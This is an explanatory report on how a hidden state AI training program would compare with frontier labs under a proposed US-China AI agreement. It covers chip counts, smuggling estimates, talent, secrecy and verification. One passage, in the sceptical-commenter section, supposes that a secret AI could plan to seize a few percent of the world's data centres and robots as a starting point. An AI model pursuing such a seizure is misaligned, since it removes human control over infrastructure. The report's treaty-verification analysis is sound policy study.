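# How a secret state AI training program would compare with frontier labs in talent, data centres and hardware upkeep

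## What a covert AI training program is and what it is compared with

A covert AI training program is a state's effort to train advanced AI while hiding the program's existence, location and chips from other states. The idea matters mainly to people who design international agreements on AI, because limits on AI development give each party a reason to cheat. Such a program is usually compared with frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that openly train and sell the most capable models. A covert program would have far fewer chips. It would also have to hire, build and repair without outsiders noticing, so it would probably get less out of each chip.

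Most published work on the subject treats China as the cheating party, and most of the figures below are for a Chinese program. The researchers who made the most detailed estimate think an American program could probably divert a similar share of the world's chips, but they have analysed that case less closely.

### How labs make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and the total amount of arithmetic is called "compute".

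The work starts with experiments. Researchers test each idea about the network's design, the training data or the training method on a small model before trying it on a large one. Most ideas fail. Some help a small model but not a bigger one, so researchers repeat the promising tests at several sizes. Experiments need the scarcest people, those with a good sense of what to try next. They also need a steady supply of chips, though the chips don't all have to work together or be in the same building.

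A large training run then combines the ideas that worked. In this one continuous job, tens of thousands of chips or more train a single model for weeks or months. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters, and the cycle repeats across a vast body of data. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one dead chip or slow cable can hold up all the others. Labs therefore build specialised data centres with very fast internal networks, heavy cooling and a large power supply. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. At this stage the lab depends more on engineers who can keep the job running than on researchers with ideas.

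Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models. It estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in the database to take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

Post-training follows the large run and turns a text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. The lab trains the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must pass a test. Specialists write the tasks and judge the answers, while the model, running on the lab's chips, generates enormous numbers of attempts.

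In the last step, deployment, the lab runs the finished model for its customers. This takes a great many chips in many data centres, plus staff to keep the service running. The lab earns money from deployment and learns where its model fails. A covert program would have almost no customers, so it could use nearly all its chips for experiments and training, known as research compute.

### The agreement that a covert program would break

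The fullest treatment of cheating comes with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by six authors that the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published in July 2026. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, when AI systems are about to take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can supervise. Each side declares its chips, admits the other's inspectors and pauses new training runs while engineers fit monitoring equipment. Research restarts in public view in 2030. Regulators steer it towards using more chips rather than developing better algorithms, because they can shut down a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Superintelligence, AI that outdoes the best human experts in every field, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *What Is AI 2040?*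 (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the authors' estimates of the chance that such a plan happens, which range from 3 to 15 percent.

*Plan A* also discusses an indefinite halt, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

Any such deal needs inspectors to confirm that the declared data centres follow the rules and that no large stock of chips sits undeclared elsewhere, though no search can make the second point certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this problem was one of the main motives behind Plan A from the start. Plan A assumes that neither government trusts the other,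 so it has to consider what a state could do undetected. It concludes that if the deal covers enough of the world's compute, a secret program could not beat the open projects in the short term, even if it gathered all the rest. Kokotajlo grants that the remainder would be enough to do a great deal over decades. The argument therefore depends on how big the remainder is and how well its owner can use it.

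### How many chips

Chips differ a lot in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's peak speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic, by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer B200 comes to about 2.5 H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that this crude measure ignores memory and software. For example, Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e but is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users.

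In one branch of Plan A, China runs a covert program with about 500,000 H100e. In a reply to a reader, one of the scenario's authors compared this with about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The research half is the fairer comparison, since the covert program has no customers to serve. That half is about 200 times what the covert program has, but all the labs share it. If five labs split it equally, each would have about forty times as many H100e as the covert program.

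The forecast of 200 million is consistent with other estimates. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million H100e for the leading designers' chips to date. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, 20 million would become about 228 million in three years.

Several other figures circulate for the covert program, and they conflict less than they seem to. The scenario has a supplement on covert projects, and Hamamoto reports that Brendan Halstead, one of the six authors, led the modelling. The supplement's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's compute. A commenter under *Plan A*, the team's post of suggestions for further research, quotes the supplement's 80 percent range as 0.1 to 1.4 percent and gives the median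 as 1.5 million H100e. The percentage and the chip count are the same estimate in different units. Hamamoto reports a threshold in the scenario of 0.001 percent of world compute, or about 2,800 H100e, which implies a world total of 280 million. Half a percent of that is 1.4 million, close to the commenter's median. The 280 million total is higher than 200 million, probably because it refers to a later point in 2029.

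The range holds only if China begins to divert chips a year before the deal, both governments act competently, and Washington gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. Replying to the commenter, the post's author added that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", so it is an estimate of what China could collect, with no discount for the chance that inspectors later find the program. The 500,000, by contrast, is an assumption that the authors made for one branch of a story, and it is a third of their own median.

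In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who worked on the text, gives a worst-case figure slightly above the top of the supplement's range. He writes that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, then supposes that China has hidden the other 1.5 percent and trains a military AI on it. The figure is ambiguous because he applies the percentage to all existing chips in one place and to China's own chips in another. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, so the first reading implies about eight times as much hidden compute as the second.

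Kokotajlo's figure of 1 percent is easy to confuse with these. He told 80,000 Hours that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres. The other 1 percent is everything smaller, including the servers of ordinary startups, and most of it has nothing to do with any secret program. The scenario's main text, as Hamamoto reports it, gives a different 1 percent figure. By the end of the deal's first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

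The table expresses the main figures as numbers of chips and as a gap with the labs. It uses a world total of 280 million H100e for the percentages and 200 million for the scenario branch, and assumes that half of each total is used for research.

| Figure | H100e | All labs' research chips per covert chip | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of world compute | 280,000 | 500 | Low end of the 80% range, before detection |
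| 500,000 H100e | 500,000 | 200 | Assumption in one branch of the scenario |
| 0.5% of world compute | 1.4 million | 100 | Median estimate, before detection |
| 1.4% of world compute | 3.9 million | 36 | High end of the 80% range, before detection |
| 1.5% of world compute | 4.2 million | 33 | Alexander's worst case: one program holds every untracked chip |

The often-quoted gap of 200 to one is therefore twice as wide as the median estimate implies. The low and high estimates differ by a factor of fourteen, which is a lot of uncertainty for a number on which the safety of an agreement would depend.

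Chip smuggling offers a real-world check. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market has grown in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100e, and scales up the total on the assumption that about a quarter of the traffic comes to light. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second separately estimates sales inside China from the number of dealers and the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

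The agreement is only partly reassuring. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is discovered, which is close to a guess (the researchers allow anything from 10 to 80 percent). ChinaTalk's own total of 452,000 H100e is similar, but it is not independent confirmation, because both it and Epoch's dealer method build on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

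Even so, a state could plausibly acquire half a million chips outside official channels. Smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had probably reached China by the end of 2025. That was about as much compute as xAI had at the time and roughly a third of China's total. A state would still have to collect the chips from many buyers, some of whom ordered two or three hundred at a time, and those buyers want to keep them. IFP, a think tank that works on technology policy, finds that past generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, so much of this stock would be near the end of its useful life by 2029. It would also be a smaller share of the world's compute, falling from about 3 percent at the end of 2025 to a third of one percent of the 200 million H100 equivalents that the scenario expects three years later.

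### Quantity and quality

So far this is only a count of chips. What a program can do with them is a separate matter, and a simple formula shows where the difference comes in. The number of operations in a training run is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips in H100e, $s$ is the peak speed of an H100, $u$ is the fraction of that peak that the chips reach in practice, and $t$ is the time for which the run makes progress.

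Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an open American national project could gather about 27 million H100e and perform around 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. At the same rate per H100e, a covert program with 500,000 H100e would perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in that time, more than fifty times the mark that Grok-3 passed in early 2025. Such a program would be small next to the labs of 2029 but large by the standards of a few years earlier.

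That rate is generous, however, at about 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100e. An H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> in the 16-bit arithmetic long standard in training. If the chips reached 40 percent of that peak, the same 500,000 would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days, about two thirds fewer than at the higher rate.

Breakdowns cut $t$ in the same way. ChinaTalk questions how many of China's smuggled chips are fit for large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. The formula leaves out other losses. Two teams can perform the same number of operations and end up with very different models, because one has better algorithms and data, or researchers who waste fewer experiments.

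The quantity of a program's compute is its number of chips, and the quality is everything that affects how much AI each chip produces. Total output is the product of the two. If a covert program got half as much from each chip as a frontier lab does, its 500,000 chips would do the work of 250,000 of the lab's, and a gap of 200 to one would become 400 to one. The chip counts above don't correct for quality, and the rest of this report is about how large that correction should be.

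## Three views of how far a covert program would fall behind

The size of the quality correction is part of a wider disagreement about how a covert program would compare with unrestrained labs. The AI Futures Project expects it to trail them by more than a decade. Some critics of Plan A think the program could catch up, because methods leak, anyone can download capable models, and AI systems can do a growing part of the research. Others expect the program to run out of working chips, get caught or never start. Nobody has been able to study such a program, and much of the debate took place in comment threads under the scenario, so most of the numbers in the debate are considered guesses.

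### A decade or more behind

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert program reaches superintelligence around 2044, according to a reader who had worked through the branch and commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The author who replied didn't dispute the date. The same reader dated the program's previous milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, to 2043. The team uses this term for systems that can do what the best human experts do, only faster and more cheaply.

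The length of the lag depends on what the covert program is compared with. Labs racing without a deal would build superintelligence in about 2030, some fourteen years before the covert program. Under the deal, the open projects reach expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, roughly eight years before the covert program. They then deliberately pause while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe, and build superintelligence in 2040. The pause lets the covert program cut its lag by about half, so it builds superintelligence four years after they do. That four-year lag is the one that matters for the agreement, and it is much shorter than "a decade or more" suggests.

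The author's explanation for the slow pace was that compute drives progress and the covert program has very little of it. Once AI systems do the research, more chips also mean more researchers. Leaked methods would help the program, and the plan assumes there will be leaks because it calls for labs to publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders can check how safe the systems are. These expected leaks are one of the main reasons the plan steers the open projects towards growth through chips.

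Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Chinese AI progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising his 80,000 Hours interview). A covert program that relied on other people's discoveries would also slow down if those discoveries came more slowly.

In Scott Alexander's worst case in *Introducing Plan A*, China hides 1.5 percent of compute. He reports the team's calculation that a dangerous military AI would still take "somewhere north of a decade". If he means 1.5 percent of the world's chips, that program has at least six times as many as the one in the scenario's branch, yet the delay is similar. Either the number of chips has little effect on the delay in the team's model, or Alexander gave only a rough figure.

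He treats the decade as a deadline by which the parties should get what they want out of the deal. He also thinks they should hurry because chips and algorithms keep improving, so an AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university's hardware. Once that happens, he argues, no deal between parties who distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects hardware needs to take decades to fall that far, so even people who foresee a long lag don't expect it to last forever.

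This deadline is a problem for the plan because the pause has no fixed end. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't learned to make AI reliably do what people intend. But a pause that ran past 2044 would let a surviving covert program get there first. The authors expect inspectors to have ruled one out by then. In the thread under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the author who explained the slow pace said that by 2040 everyone in the scenario is very confident that no covert program exists, thanks to lie detectors and to monitoring that doesn't expose private data. Even without these tools, the author thought inspectors would very likely find a program of that size, but was less sure. The scenario's confidence in 2040 therefore depends partly on lie detectors, which a member of the team, elsewhere in the thread, gave about a two-thirds chance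 of working in a world that pauses at expert-level AI.

The forecast also depends on when the deal begins. Another author wrote that covert programs become much more worrying if governments sign after AI has taken over the labs' coding, and less worrying if they sign well before. A covert program that starts later has less progress left to make and has capable AI systems to help make it. In the scenario, governments sign about a year before AI takes over the coding.

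One author on the team estimates a risk of about 20 percent that, in the agreement's first ten years, a covert program overtakes it or is on track to, forcing the other parties to respond. The author considers an open collapse the larger danger, citing a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent that the deal breaks down or badly degrades in the same period. The scenario's figure for its own branch is lower. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a passage that gives the Chinese program less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough, which the authors conclude is too low for it to be worth trying.

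The two figures measure different things. The 10 percent applies to a single program with 500,000 H100e, while the 20 percent covers programs of any size and includes those that merely look likely to win. But the 20 percent presumably already accounts for the possibility that neither side tries, and its author says the chance of a serious attempt may be low. If that chance were 50 percent, the risk given an attempt would be 40 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the projection that a program would arrive four years too late. The team has said that its members had different intuitions about covert programs while they were writing, which may explain the inconsistency.

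### Able to catch up

Critics who fear that a covert program could catch up mostly dispute the premise that progress needs so many chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers who can talk freely will probably discover and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm, which could make an AI superhuman even on modest hardware. The commenter cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks that progress now depends on people who experiment with small models and post the results online. Byrnes expects that once they have developed the new approach, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, a state with half a million hidden chips has more than enough to do so.

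This argument has some historical support. The commenter points out that Google's researchers freely published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses. Commercial secrecy has grown since then, but the commenter expects researchers to keep sharing some discoveries out of idealism.

Another reader made the point by comparing the program's chips with human brains. Suppose a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a rough and contested figure that happens to match the peak 16-bit speed of one H100. The supplement's median covert program would then have the raw processing power of about 1.5 million brains. Those chips would be ample if anyone knew how to write a program that learned as efficiently as a brain, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone is close to knowing how.

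A member of the team answered that the point supports the plan's preference for chips over algorithms, since only the algorithms reach covert programs. That is a good reason for the preference, but it doesn't make the breakthrough less likely. Another reply from the team addressed the likelihood more directly, saying that sudden improvements in network design that work with far less compute than the leading labs use have been rare, and that nothing about Plan A obviously makes them more common. This argument from the track record is reasonable, but one such breakthrough in ten years would be enough to spoil the plan.

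In the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers come close to continual learning, the ability of an AI to keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because research is public, companies all over the world notice at once, and people worry that the technique would be "a huge gift" to any covert programs.

The commenter who fears an efficient algorithm proposed punishing researchers who spread new knowledge, limiting advanced work to people with security clearances, and stationing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant in the thread under the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, so the restrictions would keep the algorithm from everyone except the two parties most able and most likely to run a covert program. The first commenter agreed that this would still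 be very bad news, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

Plan A relies mainly on regulators to slow algorithmic progress, and some readers doubt that they can. One imagined India's leading AI company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. In this example, academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, and they email an American agency with 200 staff, fifty of whom joined to protect fish from an ocean data centre. By the time the agency makes any progress with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The reader guessed that such rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Another participant said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed on a podcast that openness alone won't remove the incentive to improve algorithms and that most of the slowdown has to come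 from regulation.

Developers have also released many capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and no treaty can recall the copies. A covert program could start from one of these models and use its few chips to improve it, without repeating the large training run that produced it. One reader objected that Plan A depends on new techniques not making these models dangerous.

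The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, shares much of this concern. Its governance team wrote the example treaty mentioned above, which would restrict research as well as chips, mainly because good ideas often take little computing power to develop. MIRI cites an early study of recent innovations in AI, which found that researchers had developed and tested about two thirds of them on hardware less powerful than 16 H100s. About two thirds also took fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about 18 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. MIRI concludes that controls on chips alone would block only around a third of such innovation.

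One of Plan A's defenders in the thread claimed nearly the opposite, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both could be right, because the study counts innovations regardless of how much each one matters, while the 90 percent seems to refer to the total improvement. Researchers might find an idea on sixteen chips that helps only in a run on a hundred thousand. MIRI itself notes that many innovations need testing at larger scale. Its treaty would therefore make anyone training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations on monitored chips report the code, so that inspectors could look for unapproved methods. A covert program would avoid that check on its hidden chips, but it could run tests only on those chips.

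MIRI would also monitor researchers. It guesses that if the 500 most important ones stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. Governments could check on 500 people fairly easily, and could place auditors in companies that used to do AI research, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. But this works only while people do the research, because a government that secretly ran AI systems able to do it would have less need of the 500. MIRI wrote that AI systems weren't yet good enough to drive progress, and warned that verification would get harder once they were. That may happen soon. Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

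Even so, MIRI is optimistic that the chips and research that escape would be too little to run or scale up a serious effort. It guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e of chips would escape. The top of that range equals the program in Plan A's branch, so the two organisations disagree less about the size of a covert program than about what to do with everyone else. MIRI also admits that it has no precise definition of the research it would ban and no settled way to check compliance. Its optimism depends on governments being frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections.

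MIRI also discusses testing directly how far a covert program could get. An international authority could run a closely supervised copy of one, using only as many chips as inspectors think a cheat might have. This would give the authority evidence instead of forecasts, but it would also mean building what the treaty exists to prevent, and MIRI's author is undecided about the idea.

### Caught, broken or never begun

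The most sceptical view comes from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who is "just not as afraid of covert projects" as the AI Futures Project is. The commenter thinks a covert program would face trouble at every stage, and prefers a harsher deal in which governments destroy the machinery for making advanced chips.

The commenter argues that the political will for such a deal would exist only if Washington and Beijing were truly afraid of AI, so neither would want to build it in secret. No one else could plausibly hide 100,000 chips. If either government tried anyway, the commenter puts the chance that espionage would expose the program at over 70 percent. Other powers would then very likely bomb it, since governments that had wrecked their own chip industries would be unlikely to tolerate cheating. This estimate assumes the harsher deal. Under Plan A, chip factories keep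 running and AI is everywhere, so the commenter's reasons for expecting exposure and attack would be weaker.

The commenter believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would cripple a covert program that couldn't replace them. MIRI also expects hidden chips to burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long they last. If the five-year figure is right, a program that hid its chips in 2029 would have lost most of them by 2034, ten years before it succeeds in the scenario.

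Another participant in the thread argued that hidden compute would also tend to dwindle for other reasons during a long shutdown. Hiding chips would become more shameful as attitudes changed. New leaders and staff would create more chances for a leak, and intelligence agencies would have spent years looking for hidden chips. The program's managers might also run the chips hard enough to damage them, or sell them in a government buyback.

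The sceptical commenter doubts that a covert program would win even if it succeeded in building a slightly smarter AI. Unless the AI could produce invincible weapons in a small hidden facility, its owner would have to build robots, factories and more chips, which the rest of the world would notice if there were little advanced industry elsewhere. The commenter argues that Plan A is more exposed because it fills the world with data centres and robots, and a secret AI could plan to seize a few percent of them as a starting point.

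The case for the harsher deal has a weakness on the same point, as Kokotajlo's team noted in its reply. If everyone else stops, even a slow program eventually gets ahead. The team imagines 2040 after a full shutdown. Talks about restarting AI research have stalled, while a covert program with 100,000 chips has improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold since 2030 and is a few years from automating its research. The same program would gain little advantage under Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing. The team has modelled situations like this and doesn't think the answer is obvious.

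The sharpest exchange was about whether a government would try at all. In reply to the claim that frightened governments wouldn't, another commenter argued that fear changes the terms of a deal without removing the temptation to break it. The logic is easiest to see in a simple model. Let $x$ be the capability of the first country's AI, and let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be how well the two countries do. If they agree on the limit that is best for both together, then at that limit

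$$\frac{dU_1}{dx} + \frac{dU_2}{dx} = 0$$

More capability for the first country makes the second one less secure, so the second term is negative and the first must be positive. The first country therefore gains by going a little beyond the limit. If both countries become more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, but the first country would still gain by going a little beyond it.

The argument fails if leaders expect a secret AI to destroy its owner too. Each step towards building one then leaves the cheat worse off, and the best limit is no advanced AI at all. The argument also leaves out detection and punishment, which a verified agreement exists to provide. MIRI expects governments that believe in the danger to go as far as destroying a cheat's AI infrastructure. The sceptical commenter's own answer was that countries sometimes keep their word from a sense of honour, even when they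 would gain by cheating. The other commenter accepted this as a reason unrelated to fear.

It is also unclear how frightened governments would be. One commenter in the thread wrote that Chinese leaders currently seem to see AI as an important economic and military technology, just as the American government does. A government could also sign without being frightened. Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A state that signed for that reason would be more likely to keep its options open.

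The reader who quoted the 10 percent figure on the AI Futures Project's blog also argued that signing the deal and cheating on it would be a win for China whatever happens, because slowing America could be a goal in itself. This explains why China might sign better than it explains why China would cheat, since the deal would slow America even if China complied. A covert program would add a small chance of victory and a larger chance of discovery, which could end the deal and restart the race.

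### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four matters of fact.

The three views differ partly on whether scarce human talent still matters. If a few hundred people make most of the difference, a state that can't recruit them will be slow however many chips it has. If AI does the research, the shortage of people matters less, but automated researchers need chips, which a covert program also lacks. Automation could therefore speed up a covert program and still leave it further behind labs that can run far more automated researchers.

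How much a covert program could borrow is just as uncertain. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that it would have access to published algorithms. They disagree about how much these would help without the huge libraries of training tasks, the matching hardware and the large test runs that the open projects have.

How far the program falls behind also depends on how long chips last without servicing from their maker. If breakdowns halve the stock every five years, an eighth of it is left after fifteen, and a program that needs until 2044 is in serious trouble. If well-kept chips last much longer, the program can narrow the gap whenever the open projects stop advancing.

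The last is how much quality matters compared with quantity. The short argument for a long lag is based only on the number of chips. Poor buildings, failed runs and inexperienced staff would lengthen the lag, while a more efficient algorithm would shorten it. With a large enough algorithmic improvement, even a program with 10,000 H100e, the bottom of MIRI's range, might be dangerous.

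## Recruiting researchers and getting good work from them in secret

A covert program would have to persuade or order researchers and engineers to join, then get good work from them even though they couldn't discuss technical problems with the rest of the field. How much these difficulties slow the program depends on what researchers and engineers contribute to a model and how much of their work AI systems can do instead.

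### What the staff contribute

Researchers spend much of their time deciding which experiments should get chips. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a team member described the development of Tülu 3, a family of open models that the American nonprofit Ai2 released in November 2024. More than twenty authors worked for four months and tested about 1,000 model versions, hundreds of them from their own experimental training runs. About 80 percent of the experiments used a small model and finished within a day on 8 or 32 H100s. Another 19 percent used a medium-sized model and took two or three days. Only a handful used the largest model, with 256 chips each, and misreading the small experiments would have wasted those runs. All of this was post-training, on models that Meta had already trained.

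Large training runs rely more heavily on fewer people. A lab makes only a few a year, and a small group decides which proposed improvements to include. According to Interconnects, adding staff cannot speed up this step. Once the run starts, engineers watch for problems such as a sudden jump in the model's error. The cause might be bad data, a programming mistake or a faulty chip, and someone who has seen all three will find it sooner.

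Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work rather than from documents. A paper reports the settings that worked but rarely the dozens that failed. Even experts who share the skill can't fully agree on how to apply it, so a manual would leave out a lot. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which experienced researchers had picked the better proposal of each pair. It estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

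A team that only wants to copy existing work needs fewer people and resources. Interconnects estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work, and that two to four focused engineers could apply Tülu's published methods to another model.

The core teams are small even at the big labs, but they rely on thousands of other people to write the tasks used in post-training. Experts logged about 2.5 million hours on the platform of one supplier, Mercor, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Those hours equal the full-time work of about 4,800 people. Another supplier, Mechanize, pays software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. Meta has assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers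 to write tasks. A covert program might hide a hundred researchers, but it could hardly hide thousands of task writers. It would have to use fewer tasks, have AI write them, or use other people's.

### Hiring from a small pool

Few people have the experience needed to advance frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. The low end counts the technical staff of frontier labs. Counting every software engineer and chip company employee would bring the total to tens of millions, but most of them couldn't advance the frontier. MIRI, where Scher works, also estimates that there are 500 key researchers, which covers only the very top of this group.

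The state can recruit from only part of this pool. If it approached experts abroad, everyone who refused would know about the program. In practice it would have to rely on its own citizens, perhaps including a few who have returned from foreign labs. Plan A would make recruiting easier over time, because the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up to the frontier. Their employees would gain experience that only a few labs' staff have now.

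Those the state can reach would give up a lot by joining. Meta has offered top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes over a billion. A rich state could match a few such offers in cash, but it has no shares to hand out and its employees couldn't explain where the money came from. Researchers also build their reputations on papers and well-known models, and someone who spent ten years in a covert program would leave with no public record of their work. The state can appeal to patriotism or give orders. Orders can make researchers turn up, but good research also depends on their volunteering ideas and admitting when their favourite one has failed, which orders can't guarantee.

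The law could also deter researchers. Scher expects that an agreement making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of the earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also suggests that world leaders publicly declare such work a serious offence even when a superior orders it. A state that had made that declaration would have to explain to its recruits why it didn't apply to them. The deterrent would be weaker under Plan A, since ordinary AI research stays legal.

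Vetting shrinks the pool of candidates further. The state has to judge their loyalty and discretion before it tells them what the job is, and those qualities have little to do with a talent for choosing experiments. Scher proposes sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. A few well-publicised cases would make candidates warier of real offers.

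A secret program could also be exposed by researchers disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. AI researchers are easier to keep track of than the physicists of 1942, because they post online, speak at conferences and list their employers. Scher expects intelligence agencies to look for unusual hiring in financial records, and inspectors to interview known researchers. The people whose absence would go unnoticed are mostly recent graduates and engineers from neighbouring fields, who have the least experience of frontier training.

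### How many people can keep a secret

Everyone who joins could also expose the program. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work, and note that both have strong precedents. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that offers of asylum could cover an informant's family.

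A simple formula shows why the size of the staff matters. Let $p$ be the chance that any one person exposes the program in a given year, $n$ the number of people and $T$ the number of years. If everyone decides independently, the chance that nobody talks is

$$P = (1-p)^{nT}$$

Suppose each staff member has a one in a thousand chance of giving away the secret each year. Over the fifteen years that the covert program lasts in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a staff of 100 would have a 22 percent chance of keeping the secret, and a staff of 500 would have a chance of less than 0.1 percent.

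The rate of one in a thousand a year is only an illustration, and the real rate can be much lower in a closed country. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed them. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. At one in a thousand a year, 20,000 people working for fifteen years would have produced about 300 informants.

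A covert AI program couldn't count on the same silence. Soviet citizens could rarely travel, and many of Biopreparat's staff didn't know what their work was for. An agreement on AI would also have inspectors, which the convention lacked, and probably rewards for informants. But an AI program needs far fewer people than Biopreparat had. Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because only the data centres and chips leave much physical trace.

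AI methods also go out of date faster than biological weapons did. A germ that made a good weapon in 1975 still made one in 1985, so a weapons team could fall behind the rest of biology and still produce what it was told to. AI researchers who lost touch with their field for ten years would be using methods that everyone else had dropped. Researchers in a covert program could keep reading published work, but they couldn't ask outside researchers questions about it.

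### Working in compartments

Secret programs usually tell each person only what the job requires, so that one informant can't reveal everything. Frontier teams do nearly the opposite. Interconnects advises them to avoid silos, put the core team in one room and keep engineers close to researchers. Close contact matters because a change to a model's data can undo the benefit of a change to its design. If the groups making those changes aren't allowed to compare notes, they won't know why the result is bad.

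Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to contradict their boss. Interconnects warns of leaders who impose a technical decision that the experiments don't support, and says leaders have to learn whether a plan is working from the people who train the models. An open lab that ignores this feedback discovers its mistake when it releases a weak model. A covert program can run the standard public tests itself, but no outsider will check its methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its work, got such a check for free in early 2025, when researchers at American universities reproduced some of its results.

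A secret program would also miss out on the knowledge that staff bring when they move between rival labs, as they regularly do. Most of the first researchers Meta hired away in 2025 came from OpenAI, and a handful came from Anthropic and Google. They couldn't take documents with them, but they knew which ideas had already failed. A covert program would have to find this out for itself, and DeepSeek's record suggests that this would use up time and chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that some of DeepSeek's advances were new, but that American labs had already discovered others and kept quiet about them. DeepSeek's researchers had to spend time and chips working those out for themselves.

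Some of these conditions could suit a small covert program. Interconnects recommends small core teams and says training teams need extreme isolation from the company's other goals. A hundred people at one closed site would have no product launches or customers to support. They might also work without compartments, though each person would then know everything. Secrecy does more damage to the work as the staff grows.

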